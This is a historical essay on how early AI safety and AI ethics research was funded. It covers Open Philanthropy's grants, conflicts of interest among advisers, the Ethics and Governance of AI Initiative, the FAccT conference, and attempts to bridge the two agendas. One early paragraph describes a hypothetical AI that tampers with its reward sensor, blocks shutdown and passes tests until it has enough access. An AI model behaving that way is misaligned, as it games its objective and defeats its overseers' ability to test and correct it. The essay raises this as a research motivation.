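Karnofsky made the full case the next year in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy judged importance by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so a harm with a 10% chance of occurring had to be ten times as large as a certain one to carry the same weight. Karnofsky thought the stakes were easily large enough, but he did not put a number on the chance that transformative AI would cause a disaster if it arrived.

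In a companion post on the case for funding, Karnofsky applied the three tests to different kinds of risk. He treated loss of control as a kind of accident. His rough impression was that such a catastrophe was unlikely, because people would take precautions, but likely enough to matter given the stakes. He considered the problem neglected because only a few organisations worked on it. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research.

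His main doubt had long been whether researchers could make progress on the problem. He changed his mind partly because they described problems they could start on immediately. For example, engineers train some systems by giving them a numerical reward, as DeepMind did when it taught a program to play Atari games for points. A much more capable system might discover that it could maximize its reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, and then preventing anyone from switching the system off. It could pass every test beforehand, because it would find this strategy only once it was sophisticated enough and had enough access to the world. Researchers could look for a training method without this flaw before such a system existed.

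Misuse also met the criterion of importance. Karnofsky thought that authoritarians or terrorists with transformative AI could do almost unlimited damage, and GiveWell had found less analysis of this danger than of loss of control. He was more cautious about what money could achieve, because grantees studying misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible, which might lead governments to regulate too early. He still wanted institutions with policy expertise to work on it, even if they ended up arguing against regulation.

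Karnofsky ranked job loss lower. He accepted that automation could greatly increase inequality and worsen many people's prospects, but he was less likely to work on the problem for three reasons. It would probably come gradually, so societies could respond along the way; the damage would be less extreme and was unlikely to amount to a global catastrophe; and it was somewhat less neglected. He did not argue that money could do less about it, and he added that the ranking could easily change.

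Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Under Karnofsky's more detailed definition, AI would count as transformative if it could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs at a similar cost to human workers. Mass automation was therefore among the developments he thought might arrive within 20 years, and a change of that size would not necessarily be gradual. He warned that sudden progress could make all these risks worse. His ranking depends mainly on severity, since civilisation would probably survive even very high unemployment.

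Karnofsky also wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of 2016, which he thought posed few risks and did a lot of good. He was looking for global catastrophes from systems that did not yet exist, which excluded almost everything that AI ethics researchers studied. He therefore did not weigh problems like biased hiring or lending software against loss of control.

### Was the problem neglected?

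It was fair to call loss of control neglected in funding terms. The combined budgets of MIRI and FHI were tiny compared with the $500 million Google had paid for DeepMind alone. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale with the same focus. Researchers had also asked FLI for about 15 times as much money as it could give them, though this is weaker evidence because Open Philanthropy later suspected that some applicants had relabelled existing work.

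The funding gap was already closing when Karnofsky made his case. Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, a new non-profit AI company that said it wanted to reduce the risks, and the Leverhulme Trust had promised £10 million for a Cambridge-led centre to study the short-term and long-term effects of AI. Karnofsky acknowledged that well-funded laboratories might end up doing everything he wanted Open Philanthropy to pay for.

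Karnofsky's claim that job loss was "somewhat less neglected" is plausible but thinly supported. Economists had their own session in Puerto Rico, and more than 1,000 people signed an open letter on the digital economy in 2015. But he gave no estimate of spending on the subject, and such a small difference is a weak basis for a ranking.

Research on discrimination would also have passed the test of neglectedness in 2015, even counting the money that Microsoft and a few foundations had put into the ethics side. Open Philanthropy funded research on loss of control and not research on biased software because only a possible global catastrophe could meet its standard of importance.

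### The larger grants, 2016 to 2019

Open Philanthropy made its first big grant for AI safety research in August 2016, committing about $5.6 million over five years for Russell to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The funder expected an academic centre to help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for other researchers to enter. Russell also had the standing in mainstream AI that most people at the older safety institutes lacked.

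Funding MIRI was a harder decision. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, and credited it with drawing people into the subject. In October 2017 the foundation added $3.75 million over three years, after an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed some of MIRI's work very favourably. The foundation's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it practised what it called "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, and MIRI's approach was unlike anyone else's. In 2019 it gave MIRI a further grant of more than $2 million.

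The largest research grant, $30 million over three years, went to OpenAI in March 2017 and was worth more than four times all 37 FLI awards combined. OpenAI had far more money than any other safety grantee, and Open Philanthropy did not claim that OpenAI was short of funds. A funder that looked for neglected organisations as well as neglected causes would probably not have chosen it. Open Philanthropy was paying for influence over a company that might build the technology Open Philanthropy feared. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance.

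Its only larger AI grant in these years was $55 million for policy, given in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

### Who advised and decided

The people who defined the problem, gave the money, judged the proposals and received the grants overlapped from the beginning. Of the 37 people who led FLI's winning projects, 13 are in the Puerto Rico group photograph, and their projects received half of the money. Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi had helped organise the conference, and Russell had co-written the research priorities. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER, which shared in the largest award, and Musk advised CSER. None of this proves favouritism, since FLI had invited many of the people who knew most about the subject, and 24 of the winners are not in the photograph.

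Amodei reviewed first-round applications for Open Philanthropy and joined FLI's review panel, where he argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy believed would not otherwise have advanced. Ten of them reached the second round and four won grants. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI, co-wrote the research priorities and helped FLI run the competition. He then moved to Open Philanthropy to manage its AI programme, and his opinions of the projects appear throughout its review of the results.

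Open Philanthropy published a long list of personal ties when it announced its grant to the programme. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision, was a friend and former colleague of Dewey's. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. Five applicants had links to FHI, where Beckstead had worked. Luke Muehlhauser, a GiveWell analyst, had been MIRI's executive director, and his successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff members. Eight of the 37 awards went to people or organisations in effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy later thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without the programme.

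The same circle influenced the forecasts. Karnofsky wrote that he had discussed the arrival of transformative AI most with three advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He thought they were excellent researchers but acknowledged that they were early in their careers and did not represent the field, and he worried about an "echo chamber". To test his views, Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and held 25. Most seemed broadly supportive, though few had thought much about the risks, and some of the prominent people who were probably the most sceptical declined to talk.

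That was a reasonable way to check whether the risks were real, but a poor way to check whether they were the right ones to fund, because Open Philanthropy asked AI researchers and not people who studied the effects of existing systems. Its ties to grantees also grew closer as the grants grew larger. When Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

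## What did the first AI ethics funders pay for, and how did they define the problem?

The main early fund for AI ethics began in January 2017, two years after Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute. Two technology investors, two foundations and a financier pledged $27 million to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. They worried about software that already influenced which news people saw, who got a loan and who went to jail. They wanted more kinds of people to have a say in how engineers build AI, whereas Open Philanthropy had looked for risks of global catastrophe. In practice, they gave most of the money to two university centres. Technology companies also funded AI ethics research in these years, and by 2019 a former researcher at one of the centres was arguing that the field served those companies.

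### The donors and their reasons

Omidyar Network (2017) announced the pledges. It committed $10 million, as did Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, pledged $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta added $1 million each. About three-quarters of the money therefore came from Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, who had both grown rich through technology.

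Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the Initiative in 2022 for the research firm Caribou Digital, connect its origins to the events of 2016. That year, journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in software that the US justice system used to predict who would commit another crime. A driver died in a car running on autopilot. False stories spread on social media around the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a group meant to recommend good practice to their own industry. Martin Tisné, one of the funders, remembered a field "that hadn't taken shape at all".

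The first grants closely matched these events. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists three areas for the opening round in 2017: the quality of news and information, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles.

The Initiative's stated aim was for people to develop and use automation in ways that uphold fairness, human autonomy and justice. Its launch announcement listed questions about how to explain AI to the public, build moral values into its design, limit the harm it does, and involve more people in making it. Another question was how engineers and entrepreneurs could keep innovating and profiting while society stayed informed. Hoffman complained that the data and code behind important decisions were often invisible. Joi Ito, the director of the Media Lab, worried that machines would repeat and amplify human biases.

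Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, saw the shift of judgment from people to machines as a common thread, and warned that it could separate big decisions from human understanding and accountability. His concern was close to safety researchers' worry about control, but the announcement mentions neither catastrophe nor machines more capable than people.

This framing excluded very little and gave the Initiative no obvious way to choose between, for example, biased bail decisions and false news, so a lot depended on who picked the grantees. Open Philanthropy's three tests were narrow, but an outsider could at least see why a proposal had failed them. Etulain and colleagues found that the Initiative had never written down how its grants were supposed to bring about change, so they had to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards.

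### How the Initiative chose its grantees

Between 2017 and 2022 the Initiative awarded $23.3 million to 39 organisations, by three routes:

| Route | Awards | Sum | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two anchor institutions | 5 | $14.5 million | 62% |
| Grants found through personal and professional networks | 29 | $8.1 million | 35% |
| Open call on AI and the news | 7 | $0.75 million | 3% |

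Harvard's Berkman Klein Center received $8.3 million over three years, and the MIT Media Lab received $6.2 million over two. The launch plan also gave these two centres, the largest recipients, seats alongside the donors on the board that distributed awards. Five further grants, worth $1.3 million in total, went to other parts of Harvard. Harvard and MIT together received 68% of the money.

Tim Hwang, who had led Google's public policy work on AI, became the Initiative's director and worked with the two centres to choose projects. The Initiative deliberately adopted what the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset", which meant deciding quickly as opportunities came up, without a very formal process. Hwang and the centres found recipients for the network grants among people and organisations they already knew. The evaluators' list of grants includes one to Hwang, by then the former director,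 for an online conference on media manipulation.

Quick funding had advantages for new organisations. The Markup, a newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology, received $750,000 before it had published anything, and had raised $25 million by the end of the grant. The founders of Tattle, an Indian project that helps journalists check rumours, left their full-time jobs after receiving $100,000.

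But the method favoured people who were already connected. Universities received 80% of the money, advocacy groups 5% and news organisations 4%. The choice of anchors explains much of the universities' share, since universities received a little under half of the remaining money. The evaluators counted only six grantees based outside the United States, though they seem to have overlooked a Canadian university.

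The Future of Life Institute had also funded many people it knew, but strangers could enter its competition. The Initiative held only one open call, in 2019, and limited it to one subject. It had no competition for a researcher who studied, for example, biased lending and knew nobody at Harvard, at MIT or in Hwang's circle.

### What the grants paid for

The first round of grants included $5.9 million for the anchor institutions and $1.7 million for seven other groups. AI Now, a new research group in New York, was to study bias, data collection and healthcare. Data & Society studied the hidden human labour behind supposedly intelligent systems. Access Now, a digital rights group, helped European regulators prepare for a new data protection law, and a centre at Cambridge studied how to make AI systems interpretable enough to comply with that law.

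Discrimination was only one of the Initiative's subjects. More than a third of the money outside the anchors went to journalism and research on misinformation, including $700,000 for a Harvard centre that studied media manipulation and $275,000 for psychologists at the University of Regina who tested ways to stop people sharing false news. Berkeley received $400,000 for research on fair and explainable decision systems. The Data Nutrition Project received $230,000 to design labels for datasets, similar to food labels. It assessed major collections of skin images used in dermatology and found that none represented the range of human skin colour.

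At the Media Lab, the best-known project was the Moral Machine, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The Initiative also gave $250,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, to survey AI experts about the future. The donors evidently had no objection in principle to work on more advanced AI.

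The sums were small compared with the safety grants of the same years. Over five years, the Initiative awarded less in total than the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017.

### What the evaluation found

The Miami Foundation, which managed the money, hired Caribou Digital in 2021 to find out what the grants had achieved. Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents, including grantees' proposals and reports. They interviewed 25 grantees, three people who worked for the anchors and two from outside organisations. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, eight of whom replied. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from people who had received the money, and the study did not compare grantees with similar groups that got no grant.

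Ten of the 39 grantees linked a specific change in policy or company practice to their work. The government changes were mostly local and in the United States. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped win eight local bans on government use of face surveillance. In New York, the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined a campaign for a law that makes the police publish how they use surveillance technology. The main exception was Canada, where the federal government adopted a form of the algorithmic impact assessment that AI Now had promoted.

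Some of these claims are much better supported than others. The ACLU named the lawyer it had hired with the grant and described the lawyer's work on the campaign. Amazon itself described how a paper by Oxford researchers led it to add a bias test to its cloud software. Mozilla, by contrast, listed Pinterest's and Twitter's bans on political advertising among the changes its fellows had contributed to, but acknowledged that the connection was hard to prove. Companies had many reasons to drop political advertising in those years.

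Grantees may also have had influence they could not report. Several told the evaluators that companies rarely admit to taking advice, and that they could not describe their influence themselves because they were bound by confidentiality agreements or wanted to stay on good terms with the companies.

The research had uneven success. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and 31% had five or fewer. Seven grantees, who received 6% of the money, reported no effects beyond the papers or prototypes they produced.

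The Initiative did worse at one of its main purposes, bringing computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists together under a "common roof". Many individual projects mixed disciplines, but nobody made an official effort to connect the projects, and the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab did not keep up their collaboration. Some interviewees said that a community of AI ethics researchers definitely existed and that the two centres had helped to build it, but one respondent called the field "a morass".

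### From workshop to conference

The Initiative's most successful field-building grant was $166,714, less than 1% of its money, for the workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency that Hardt and Barocas had started in 2014. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) recount in *Taking Stock at FAccT* that the workshop had moved between large machine-learning conferences. The grant helped the organisers turn it into a separate conference.

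The organisers of the conference now called ACM FAccT held the first one at New York University's law school in February 2018. They expected more than 450 people and had accepted 17 papers. One of the two prizewinning papers measured how much accuracy a program loses when its designers make it fairer. The other examined software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps staff decide which reports of child mistreatment to follow up. The organisers wanted more papers like the second, which combined statistics with attention to the social setting.

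Barocas told the evaluators that countless people had met at the conference and written a paper together for the next one, often across disciplines. The organisers also said the conference had made the subject respectable in technical fields that had not taken it seriously.

The conference would probably have become independent at some point without the Initiative's money, though the money most likely made this happen sooner. MacArthur, Google, Facebook and the software company H2O.ai also paid for the 2018 meeting. Research was already growing so quickly that the organisers, who had planned to maintain an annotated bibliography of the field, found this impossible within the first year of the grant.

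The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a scientific society, adopted the conference in 2019. According to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026), researchers submitted 985 papers for the 2026 meeting, up from 812 the year before, and the organisers accepted 325. The largest group, 115 papers, deals with how to evaluate AI systems, and 30 deal mainly with law and policy.

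### The charge against "ethical AI"

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group at the Media Lab and left in August 2019, when Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December, Ochigame argued in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) that technology companies had promoted AI ethics to avoid laws they did not want.

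Ochigame argues that a government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or even ban the technology. Companies accept the first two options but oppose the third. Ochigame thinks research on fairness and bias suits them because it suggests that engineers can fix a controversial product.

Facial recognition was the main example. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had passed strict bans, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law requiring bias tests instead. Software can pass such a test and still let the police track people across a city. Large companies may even prefer mild regulation to none, because they can afford specialist compliance teams more easily than smaller rivals.

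Ochigame dated the companies' effort from 2016, the year they founded the Partnership on AI. In January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich, and in March Amazon and the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. AI Now had received money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind as well as from the Initiative.

Corporate interest went back further in at least one case. Cynthia Dwork told Ochigame in 2017 that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, and that managers at Microsoft had also encouraged her research on fairness. The company was developing a new advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame did not doubt her sincerity.

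The most detailed evidence concerns a California law that replaced cash bail and expanded the use of software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership on AI asked its academic members, including the Media Lab, to contribute to a statement on how courts should use these scores. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use them at all. The scores rely on records of arrests and convictions, which partly reflect where and whom the police choose to search, so better statistics cannot remove the bias.

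The draft statement listed minimum requirements for responsible use. One of the researchers warned that it would legitimise the software by treating the problem as a technical one. The Partnership's staff then added that many experts believed nobody should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing. The researchers urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito wrote to a financier that the Partnership did "water down" what his group said about bail software, but the Media Lab remained a member.

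These internal messages are good evidence that the Partnership weakened its academic members' position in that case, but weaker evidence about AI ethics as a whole, which Ochigame describes as "a field conjured by a corporate lobby". Friedman and Nissenbaum were publishing on biased software 20 years before the Partnership existed, and the fairness workshop began two years before it did. None of the Partnership's big companies sold bail software, so they had no sales to protect, which Ochigame thinks made it easier for them to accept the added sentence.

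### How well the charge fits the grants

The Initiative funded groups that wanted bans, which its donors would have avoided if they had simply served the companies. It gave the Massachusetts ACLU $500,000, its fourth-largest grant outside the anchors, for a campaign to stop governments using face surveillance. Somerville, which Ochigame uses as an example, is in the same state. The Initiative also paid for legal research at Harvard on AI in warfare. The evaluators report that this research influenced the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

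The Initiative's two anchor centres produced work that the companies' supposed agenda would have ruled out. The Initiative's publications include a statement by Media Lab researchers and others that technical flaws in pretrial risk scores raise "grave concerns". The two centres also helped draft a letter asking Massachusetts legislators to examine such scores more thoroughly, and the legislators changed their bill accordingly.

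But Ochigame had claimed only that most well-funded work fitted the companies' agenda, and the sums are consistent with that. The ACLU's grant was 2% of the total. Amazon's new bias test, which was based on the Oxford paper *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, is the kind of adjustment Ochigame had in mind, since it lets customers check their software for discrimination and continue using it.

The donors were also not fully independent of the companies. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, and the Initiative's director had come from Google. Still, the Initiative's money did not come from the companies, and Ochigame argued at the time that this left the Media Lab free to break with the Partnership. The Lab chose not to, which suggests that independent funding was not enough to make it act independently. Omidyar also funded The Intercept, which published the attack.

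Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, nor did Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had helped set up the Partnership. Microsoft declined to comment on Dwork's account. According to Ochigame, Ito and Suleyman had agreed in a private meeting that AI ethics had become a form of "whitewashing", but said their first intentions had been better. The Partnership said it was a resource for policymakers, not a lobbying organisation.

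The Initiative's closest thing to an answer is in the 2022 evaluation, where its leaders told Etulain and colleagues that they had meant the Initiative as a counterweight to the companies. Zittrain worried that AI research would advance wherever there were the most data and PhDs, which increasingly meant inside large companies. One grantee, Access Now, came to share Ochigame's opinion of the Partnership and left it in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes.

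Critics of AI ethics have continued to draw on Ochigame's article. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reprinted it alongside several other critiques.

### Company money at the fairness conference

Researchers in the field made a similar complaint about their own conference. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) lists the conference's sponsors for 2019 and 2021. About half were technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Twitter, and most of the rest were foundations, such as Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar's Luminate. At least nine members of the steering committee worked for technology companies.

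Their main example was a 2021 paper on Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid a university team to check whether the software met a US discrimination standard, under which each group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If half of the men pass, at least 40% of the women should. The software met the standard, and Pymetrics then advertised it as independently audited. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and the company had set the scope of the audit.

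The paper disclosed these arrangements and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the methods or the results. Young and colleagues accepted that the authors had been open but doubted they would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They also objected that the audit adopted the company's definition of fairness without asking whether employers should screen people in this way. They compared the case with medicine, where reviews of many clinical trials have found that company-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor's product. AI ethics has no comparable body of evidence, and one paper cannot show how common the problem is.

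Other members of the conference shared the concern. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) includes an anonymous survey of 60 authors, reviewers and organisers, one of whom wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". However, the conference published both of these critiques and has since asked authors to disclose their funding more fully.

The argument over company funding continues, partly because the money is useful. In 2025 Dudy and colleagues invited people connected with the conference to vote on statements about its future, and 128 took part. They were divided over how much company funding was acceptable, but 72% disagreed with ending financial support for attendees to reduce the conference's reliance on sponsors, and only 3% agreed.

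### Foundations and the independent institutes

Older foundations funded some of the groups most critical of technology companies. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Their research helped persuade Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from facial recognition in 2020. Buolamwini continued the work through the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group that has received at least $1.9 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and Mozilla foundations.

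Gebru left Google at the end of 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Young and colleagues accuse the company of trying to censor the paper. The next year she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to study harm to marginalised groups without influence from large technology companies. It began with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center.

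These foundations saw AI as part of a wider problem of inequality. Ford also started a fund at the grantmaker Borealis Philanthropy to support work against algorithmic bias towards disabled people. Eric Sears of MacArthur told the Initiative's evaluators that most AI fellowships went to people who were already established and well off, and that donors should do more for people from historically marginalised communities. Funders with this aim cared almost as much about who did the research as about what it found, and to them the Initiative's concentration on Harvard and MIT looked like a weakness.

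## Who funded work across both agendas, and what came of it?

A few funders paid for both kinds of work. The largest early grant came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects. In December 2015 it promised Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a centre on the future of intelligence. Researchers on catastrophic risk have since worked there alongside researchers on gender and injustice. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative gave about 2% of its money to this centre and to an Oxford group on the safety side. Technology companies paid for the Partnership on AI, where their staff met academics and campaigners. The lasting connections were mostly between people who shared an employer or a research project.

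### A centre with roots in AI safety

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence began on the safety side. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that the proposal came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he ran. Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, became director of the new centre, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom was to lead a branch at Oxford, Russell one at Berkeley and Murray Shanahan one at Imperial College London. Bostrom and Russell had both won grants from the Future of Life Institute five months earlier.

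The founders started from the Puerto Rico conference. They made long-term AI safety the core of the plan, but wanted a broader remit than CSER's focus on catastrophe and superintelligence. They named one near-term problem, autonomous weapons. Their announcement did not mention bias or privacy, and none of the researchers who started the fairness workshop in 2014 was among the leaders.

The Leverhulme Trust had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking" without setting out to fund AI. The centre was one of four that won the competition, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. The applicants therefore defined the problem themselves, whereas Open Philanthropy and the Initiative's donors each started with their own definition. This also left the centre free to change its priorities.

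The Leverhulme grant was for ten years, far longer than the Future of Life Institute's grants. It was to pay for about ten postdoctoral posts, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the most important things the centre could do was to give talented people reason to expect lasting careers in the subject.

### What the centre worked on

The centre opened in October 2016, and fairness soon became part of its work. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes ten projects, most of which employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. The technical projects covered how to align AI with human values and how to make machine-learning systems fair, trustworthy and interpretable. Others dealt with democracy and the stories people tell about AI.

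The range of work later grew wider still. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has one programme on making the long-term development of AI safe, another on fairness and accountability in society today, and a third on the cultural background of AI and its consequences for social justice. Researchers in the justice programme studied fictional and factual accounts of intelligent machines with the Royal Society, and the centre received funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind to extend the study beyond the English-speaking West. The centre's research on gender and AI draws on feminist, queer and postcolonial theory and differs greatly from the Puerto Rico agenda.

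Some people worked on both sides of the Leverhulme Centre. A project on the global politics of AI belongs to both the long-term programme and the justice programme, and one of its two chairs, Haydn Belfield, also works on existential risk at CSER. The centre lists Eleanor Drage, who works on gender and AI, in its long-term programme. This is good evidence that the two sides shared staff, but weaker evidence that they shared research, since colleagues can appear on the same list without writing a paper together. The long-term programme is also a joint venture with CSER, so that part of the centre has stayed close to the institute that proposed it.

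The centre also had some influence on government. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits it with getting AI governance into the remit of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Universities have good reason to overstate their influence in such accounts, but this one quotes Cora Govett, a civil servant involved, as saying that the centre's Stephen Cave had "heavily shaped" the new body's early programme.

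### The case for a bridge

The centre also gave its researchers a reason to argue that the two agendas belonged together. Baum (2018) had already argued this in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was a poor use of attention. He wanted instead to distinguish people who develop AI out of intellectual interest from those who develop it for the good of society, which would put presentists and futurists mostly on the same side.

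In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in a machine-learning journal, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that people concerned with the distant future should care about present problems because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could strongly affect what happens later. They also argued that people concerned with privacy or biased software could use the other side's forecasts and contingency planning.

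The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. If a government makes employers explain why their software rejected a job applicant, it gains experience and legal precedents that it could use for far more capable systems. It is harder to see how a forecast of superhuman AI would help someone auditing that software this year. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore gave safety researchers more reason to take an interest in ethics than they gave ethics researchers to take an interest in safety.

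The next year, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, questioned the distinction itself. Carina Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Jess Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre. They thought that people used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the AI exists now or would be much more advanced.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects come soon or much later.
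- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate about it.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harm of every size or give priority to the largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near on one scale and far on another. Software that screens job applicants needs only present-day AI, but if it keeps some groups out of good jobs for a generation, the resulting inequality could last a very long time. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected questions like this because neither camp considered them part of its work.

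Prunkl and Whittlestone also used the scheme to explain a dispute. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the danger now, and the language of two camps had made this harder to see.

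Their map of institutions, which uses only the first two scales, fits the funding history fairly well. AI Now, which the Initiative supported, is in the corner for present systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford focuses mostly on the long-term effects of both present and future systems. The Leverhulme Centre covers a much larger area than either. But the map leaves out extremity, the scale that mattered most to Open Philanthropy and would have done so even with clearer vocabulary.

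Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, left such disagreements unsettled and borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, a civil-rights lawyer and a safety researcher might both want outside inspectors to test hiring software, the lawyer to find discrimination and the researcher to give inspectors practice before more dangerous systems arrive. They could campaign for the same rule while still disagreeing about which danger is worse. This approach requires less of both sides than Baum's new factions, and it suits policy better than research, where someone still has to choose which question to study.

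Each of these four proposals had an author at an institute for catastrophic risk or at the centre that CSER had planned. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Matthijs Maas at CSER. Four papers are a small sample, but they suggest that safety researchers reached out more than ethics researchers did. Safety researchers also had more to gain, since work on present harms could make their own subject look less speculative.

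### Grants from the ethics fund to the safety side

The Initiative had the money to connect the two agendas from the other side, but it spent little of it that way. In the list of grants that Etulain and colleagues compiled, the Leverhulme Centre received $252,291, about as much as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The Cambridge grant, for work on interpretability and European data protection law, paid for both workshops and technical research. The evaluators' bibliography includes a paper by Tameem Adel, Ghahramani and Adrian Weller on making the inner workings of neural networks easier to interpret, and another by the same three and Isabel Valera on training a network to be fair. Weller also wrote with the legal scholar Karen Yeung about what lawyers and machine-learning researchers mean by "transparency". Roytburg and Miller's word lists would have split this research between the two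 fields, but the same small group did all of it.

The Oxford grant paid for surveys, some of which safety donors also helped fund. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a report on American public opinion, lists as funders the Initiative's fund and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. (Etulain and colleagues say that a public survey had received money but was still unpublished, so they may mean a later one.) *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which asked machine-learning researchers when they expected various advances, acknowledges support from the Initiative, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund. The Initiative's grant also helped fund a paper on machine-learning researchers' views on ethics and governance.

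Both sets of donors could use these results without agreeing on which danger was worse, and Stix and Maas later recommended a similar approach to policy. But donors funded work across the two agendas more than people from the two sides worked together. The survey team belonged to the safety side, and the grant did not require it to work with AI Now or the fairness conference's organizers.

### The Partnership on AI

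Partnership on AI, the technology companies' own forum, claimed both sets of concerns from the start. In its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020), founding executive director Terah Lyons wrote that AI was already having "a transformative impact", and spoke of a responsibility to make it "fair, safe, just, and inclusive". Karnofsky had used a word close to "transformative" for a change that had not happened yet. The Initiative also supported the Partnership indirectly, because Data & Society used part of its $200,000 grant from the Initiative to advise the Partnership and join its working groups.

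VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* reports that the Partnership did not engage with specific policies until more than two years after its founding. It then called for special visas for AI researchers and opposed using algorithms to decide who stays in jail before trial, a firmer position than in the draft Ochigame had criticised. Its staff wrote the position papers and rarely disclosed which members had contributed, so outsiders could not tell how much members had shared in the work.

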